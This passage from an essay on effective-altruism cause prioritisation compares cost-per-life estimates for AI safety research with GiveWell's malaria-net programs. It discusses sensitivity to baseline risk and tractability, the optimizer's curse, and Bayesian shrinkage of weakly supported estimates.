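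Nets save a similar number of people per $1 million, but within a small population. In Uganda, $1 million protects about 45,000 young children and prevents around half of their malaria deaths. An effect that large can show up in household surveys, such as the one GiveWell used to compare families on opposite sides of provincial borders in the DRC, whereas 200 lives saved among 8.2 billion people would be too few to detect this way.

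### Which choices change the ranking

The next table starts from Denkenberger and colleagues' average inputs, which give $70 per life. It changes one choice at a time, except in the row that combines two. Tractability here means how much of the risk doubling research would remove.

| Choice | AI safety, per life | Times as cost-effective as GiveWell at $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $70 | 71 |
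| Baseline risk of 50% instead of 5.4% | $8 | 660 |
| Baseline risk of 0.75% | $500 | 10 |
| Tractability of 0.1% instead of 3% | $2,100 | 2.4 |
| Baseline risk of 0.75% and tractability of 0.1% | $15,000 | 0.3 |
| 70% of the work would have happened anyway | $230 | 21 |
| 90 billion people at stake, including future people | $6 | 780 |

To reverse the ranking alone, the baseline risk would have to be below 0.08%, far lower than typical survey answers. Tractability would have to be below about 0.04% to do the same. Denkenberger and colleagues think it is almost certainly higher, but they have no measurement to support this. AI safety falls behind GiveWell when both inputs are set to pessimistic values, each taken from a published model.

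Counting future people pushes the result the other way, and Hazem's figure of 90 billion is modest. The totals in Rethink Priorities' model are so much larger that, with them, no input in this table would matter.

**Age weights.** GiveWell values preventing a death differently depending on the person's age, and extinction would kill people of all ages. Preventing a child's death from malaria counts for 116 units of value, while preventing the death of a 40-year-old, a rough stand-in for the average person, counts for 86. But GiveWell's cost per life already includes some older people. It expected its $96 million grant for malaria nets to save about 17,000 children under five and 10,000 older people, which averages about 100 units each. Counting 86 units per life instead of 100 lowers AI safety's relative value by only about 14%.

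Measuring in dollars per life has a larger effect, because it leaves out every benefit of nets except preventing deaths. At $70 per life and 86 units of value per death averted, AI safety is around 370 times as cost-effective as the benchmark. Nets in Uganda are 15.5 times as cost-effective as the benchmark when higher incomes and other benefits are included. Including them reduces AI safety's advantage from 71-fold to 24-fold.

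Sempere's $33 per life is an average over the AI safety field's past work. If returns diminish as they do in the 2023 microdoom post, the next dollar would save lives at about $240 each. GiveWell's published costs are also averages over past grants, and it expects future grants to be less cost-effective. If its next dollar saves lives at $8,000 each, as in its hypothetical net example, the advantage of AI safety falls from 150-fold for average spending to 33-fold for the next dollar. Comparing one cause's average cost with the other's marginal cost would be misleading, whichever cause's average is used.

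GiveWell's figures also include many deductions that most AI safety estimates lack. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum traced them for a $71.5 million vitamin A grant from January 2023. Before any adjustments, the grant's modeled cost per life saved was $260. Adjusting for internal and external validity raised this to $770, and the remaining adjustments raised it to about $1,450. The commenter noted that most rough estimates presented as beating GiveWell's are comparable to the unadjusted $260, but people compare them with the fully adjusted figure.

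### Two kinds of range

GiveWell's range of $3,500 to $5,500 describes four different programs, so it is little help in judging how wrong any one estimate might be. Its range for the DRC does describe uncertainty, but covers only the middle 50% of the possibilities, while the range from the AI safety simulation by Denkenberger and colleagues covers 90%. The DRC range spans a factor of 3.9. If the errors follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that can be several times too high or too low, the 90% range would span a factor of about 27, which is still far narrower than the factor of 750 for AI safety.

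The ranges also differ in what could narrow them. Much of the uncertainty about nets concerns things that surveyors can count. In the DRC, GiveWell estimates that 8% of nets go missing before delivery, that 87% of young children sleep under a net after a campaign, and that about half the nets are worn out after 18 months. Next year's surveys could correct all three estimates. Sempere's range depends mostly on how much risk the AI safety community has removed so far, which another year of data won't reveal.

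The ranges also describe different kinds of results. Spending $1 million on nets would probably save about 200 lives, though the number could be 80 or 300. By Sempere's median, the same donation to AI safety saves about 31,000 lives in expectation, but has a more than 99.999% chance of making no difference to whether humanity survives.

Estimates of the cost-effectiveness of global health work mostly agree. In 2022 Coefficient Giving found that its method rated the same grants 18% more cost-effective than GiveWell's did. In AI safety, five of the eight other estimates in the comparison table fall outside Denkenberger and colleagues' range, four below it and one above. Their simulation shows how uncertain its inputs make the result, but they say the uncertainty it leaves out is larger.

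## Should weakly supported estimates be marked down?

Most cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety are much higher than GiveWell's and much less certain. Taking both at face value ranks AI safety far higher, but is vulnerable to the optimizer's curse, which Haber warned GiveWell about. The most uncertain options are the most likely to rank first by luck. The usual remedy, which GiveWell applied to deworming, is to move each estimate toward what one would have expected without it. Whether malaria nets or AI safety ranks higher then depends mostly on that prior expectation.

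### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. Suppose three projects have the same value, and the random error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be too high by 0.85 on average. The overestimate is smaller when the projects' true values differ. If the true values are one unit apart, the analyst picks the best project 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen one by 0.54 on average, according to Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which corrected the original figure of 0.22.

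The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is excessive optimism about the chosen option, rather than a bad choice. That is right when all the estimates are equally reliable, because marking them all down by the same rule doesn't change their order. When some are much less reliable than others, the choice can also be wrong.

In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated a choice between 15 well-studied projects and 15 speculative ones. The true effects all came from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 100 lives per $1 million, but the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for the well-studied projects and 200 for the speculative ones. A speculative project had the highest estimate in 93% of the runs, and it was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative projects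 saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the one with the highest estimate. A commenter in the forum discussion *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worried that comparisons between AI safety research and cash transfers have this problem, because the uncertainty about the research is so much larger.

The simulation is less conclusive than it seems because it assumes that the true effects of speculative projects vary no more than those of well-studied ones. People who favor AI safety would reject that assumption.

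### Karnofsky's argument

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued for marking down weakly supported estimates. He was responding to donors who multiply rough guesses together and give wherever the product is largest. Some of them had told him that charities working against extinction must be the best, because any imaginable chance of success would justify the cost.

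Karnofsky illustrates the alternative with a website that ranks beers. The site treats every beer as though it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scores 3.97, and one with a hundred such reviews scores 4.88. The 3.66 is a prior, the score one would expect of a beer before reading its reviews. The number of extra reviews is a judgment, and he recalls that the rankings changed dramatically when the site reduced it.

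Charities don't have reviews to count, so he uses the size of the likely error instead of the number of reviews. In one example, the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and somebody estimates an action's value at *X*, with an error whose standard deviation is also *X*. The adjusted value is *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01, so the larger claim deserves less weight.

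He also objects to discounts that only look cautious. The right discount depends on how unreliable the estimate is and how far it lies from the prior, so a donor who multiplies a wild estimate by 1% to be conservative may still be discounting it far too little.

### The formula

The values of charities differ by large factors, so it makes sense to apply the adjustment on a logarithmic scale, where one unit is one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. Let *m* be the logarithm (base 10) of the prior's median, *x* the logarithm of the estimate, *τ* the prior's standard deviation and *σ* the standard deviation of the error. If the prior and the error both follow normal distributions on this scale:

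share kept = 1 ÷ (1 + (*σ* ÷ *τ*)²)

adjusted logarithm = *m* + share kept × (*x* − *m*)

Ten to the power of the adjusted logarithm gives the median. The mean is higher, because the possibilities above the median stretch much further than those below it:

mean = median × e^(2.65 × *σ*² × share kept)

A large error alone doesn't justify a large discount. As titotal points out, if estimates for one kind of project are twice as uncertain as those for another, but its true effects are also twice as spread out, both deserve the same discount.

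### Nets and an AI safety grant

In this invented example, GiveWell estimates a bed-net program at 10 times the benchmark, with an error of 0.25 orders of magnitude, and somebody else estimates an AI safety grant at 1,000 times the benchmark, with an error of 2 orders of magnitude. The prior has a median equal to the benchmark, and the table shows the results with three different widths.

| Spread of the prior | Nets: share kept | Nets: median (mean) | AI grant: share kept | AI grant: median (mean) |
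|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 orders | 80% | 6.3x (7x) | 6% | 1.5x (3x) |
| 1 order | 94% | 8.7x (10x) | 20% | 4x (33x) |
| 1.5 orders | 97% | 9.4x (11x) | 36% | 12x (550x) |

With the narrow prior, nets have the higher median and the higher mean. With the wide prior, the AI grant's median is slightly higher and its mean is 50 times as high. The grant's mean overtakes that of nets when the prior's spread reaches about 0.76 orders of magnitude, and its median does so at about 1.4. Between those spreads, the grant has the higher mean and nets have the higher median.

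A donor who wants to do the most good on average should compare the means. But about two thirds of the 550x comes from the best 1% of the possibilities, and a donor who dislikes long shots may prefer nets for that reason alone. That preference reflects the donor's attitude to risk and is no reason to change the estimate.

The results also depend on the assumed errors. An error of 0.25 orders of magnitude means that GiveWell is usually within a factor of 1.8 of the truth. Its reviews of past grants suggest a factor of two or three, or roughly 0.4 orders, and the narrow prior would then lower nets to about 4x. For AI safety, the simulation by Denkenberger and colleagues has a 90% range that spans a factor of 750, which implies an error of only 0.87 orders. With that error, even the narrow prior would leave the AI grant at 5.5x, with a mean of 9x, about level with nets. But Denkenberger and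 colleagues say they left out more uncertainty than they included, so an assumed error of 2 orders is not obviously too pessimistic.

The result also depends on whether the original 1,000x was a median or a mean. Guy Srinivasan, a commenter on Karnofsky's post, noticed a confusion between the two in the mathematics behind the post. The table treats the estimates as medians. If the 1,000x is the average of a simulation with an error of 2 orders of magnitude, the simulation's median is only 0.025x. The wide prior would then give the AI grant a mean of about 12x, compared with 9x for nets. The average of a very wide simulation already includes the extreme results that make the last mean in the table so large.

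### Which prior fits work on extinction?

Nobody can look up the right prior. Karnofsky asks whether the prior for a deworming charity should be based on the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average of everything people do to help others, and notes that we have none of these averages. The prior's spread is no easier to estimate, because we rarely observe true effectiveness, as titotal says, and we come closest to observing it in fields where uncertainty was small to begin with.

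David Barry, another commenter on the 2011 post, showed how much the spread matters even within global health. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved for a schistosomiasis program and assumed the program was in the top 5%. If the middle 95% of programs covered four orders of magnitude, as he thought GiveWell believed, a typical program should cost about $4,500 per life. If they covered one order, as he thought the charity recommender Giving What We Can believed, it should cost $260. Four orders correspond to a spread of 1 in the table, where nets have the higher median and the AI grant has the higher mean.

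One can test a prior for AI safety by checking what it implies. If $1 million averts one microdoom, it saves 8,200 lives in expectation, which is over 200 times the benchmark. The narrow prior gives this a chance of roughly one in a million, and the wide one about 6%. Odds of a million to one against seem hard to justify when nobody has measured what AI safety research achieves. A prior that describes health charities well can be far too narrow for a project that could benefit everyone alive.

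Even if the prior's width is right, its center may be too high. Many research grants presumably achieve nothing, and Karnofsky reports that the more GiveWell investigates an estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it finds. If the wide prior for AI safety had a median of a hundredth of the benchmark, the grant's adjusted median would fall from 12x to 0.6x. Its adjusted mean would fall to 29x, which is still higher than the figure for nets.

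The philosopher Toby Ord agreed with Karnofsky that estimates need adjusting, and compared the adjustment to expecting someone who scores 150 on one IQ test to score lower on the next. But he denied that a normal or log-normal prior suits extreme cases such as extinction. He said that even health programs don't fit such a prior, because some do harm and others save more money than they cost. Karnofsky replied that a log-normal prior was a better approximation for extinction than Ord thought, and that most of his own argument didn't depend on it.

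The shape of the prior matters a great deal for the AI grant. A prior with heavier tails, which treats extraordinary projects as more common, marks down large estimates less. One way to build such a prior is to mix the two in the table. If a donor is 90% confident in the narrow prior and 10% in the wide one, the AI grant's median barely moves, from 1.5x to about 1.7x, but its mean rises from 3x to about 65x, while the mean for nets is about 8x. Even with only 1% confidence in the wide prior, the AI grant has the higher mean, at 9x against 7x for nets. A donor who compares means would therefore favor nets only if they were almost certain that extraordinary projects don't exist.

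The lower end of the distribution matters too, for the reason Ord gave. A log-normal distribution can't take negative values, so every mean in the table assumes that the grant can't do harm. If harm were as likely as benefit and just as large, the mean would be zero, no matter how wide the prior was.

### Ignorance in the form of a number

Luke Muehlhauser, who then worked on AI risk, called the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward" in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Christian Smith disagrees. He was a research analyst at GiveWell for two and a half years and, for most of that time, the main person responsible for its cost-effectiveness analyses. In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, he calls the solution a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple procedure that needs something we don't have. In this case,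 we lack a record of many past estimates alongside the true values.

Christian Smith writes that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". He tries, for example, to estimate the chance that scientists will copy a whole human brain into a computer in his lifetime. He first thinks of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and compromises on 1 in 1,000. This number would be used in a model just like the probability of heads in a coin toss. Smith is also unconvinced by Karnofsky's preference for an intuitive prior over a formal one. He argues that anyone who really has a prior could draw it and do the calculation. If Karnofsky can't, Smith says, then Karnofsky is recommending ordinary good judgment and should not call it Bayesian.

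The table supports this warning. A reader told that an AI grant is worth "12x after Bayesian adjustment" may think the number is a careful result, when the analyst could have produced 1.5x by choosing a different width. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky's post and had similar doubts. He commented that he meant the adjustment to show why rough estimates mislead, and that it is much harder to use for a precise calculation.

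Christian Smith quotes Nate Soares, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as holding that people have to turn their uncertainty into probabilities in order to act. Smith answers, correctly, that he can decide without doing so, but the formula can still show what a decision would commit him to. A donor who accepts the two estimates and their errors, cares only about the average result, and still chooses nets is acting as though the prior's spread were below 0.76 orders. She may find that she doesn't believe this, or that she chose nets because she dislikes long shots. The formula is more useful for this kind of check than for producing a corrected multiple.

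Christian Smith would rather assess a project with several different models, and fund work whose results come back soon enough to test them. Nets do well by this standard because trials, national data and what we know about mosquitoes all suggest that they work. Karnofsky gives similar advice, and the formula supports it. If four independent analyses each put the AI grant at 1,000x with an error of 2 orders of magnitude, their average would have an error of 1 order, and the narrow prior would give a median of 4x instead of 1.5x. The published AI safety models are not independent, because nearly all of them depend on someone's guess about the fraction of the risk that research removes.

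### Adjusting the inputs instead

GiveWell prefers to mark down the inputs it doubts, as it does with deworming. It argues that adjusting the final result as well would count the same doubts twice. In principle, its approach has the same effect as the formula. If every input is the analyst's best estimate after weighing the evidence against a sensible prior, the result needs no further correction for ranking first.

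titotal respects this defense but doesn't fully accept it. If GiveWell studies two programs equally hard and one remains far more uncertain, titotal suspects that GiveWell will still treat the two estimates as equally valid, which favors the uncertain one. That would happen if staff marked down only the inputs that looked suspicious and let through those that were merely noisy, as GiveWell did with its figures for insecticide resistance in Chad and Nigeria.

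titotal expects the curse to be worse for speculative causes, and found no discussion of it in Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model. (The newer model's upside-skeptical profile does discount the best results, but by a fixed percentile instead of by how weak the evidence is.) AI safety modelers could copy GiveWell's approach for some of their inputs. Salaries are easy to check, and surveys give at least a range of opinion on the baseline risk. A modeler who had deliberately chosen pessimistic values, as Hazem tried to do in his career calculator, should not then shrink the result as though it were a neutral estimate.

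The share of the risk that research removes is harder to adjust. GiveWell can compare deworming with other health programs, but a modeler who doubts that doubling the research removes 3% of the risk has no typical figure to adjust toward. If she assumes the typical figure is 3%, the estimate won't change, and if she assumes it is 0.03%, the estimate will fall most of the way to 0.03%.
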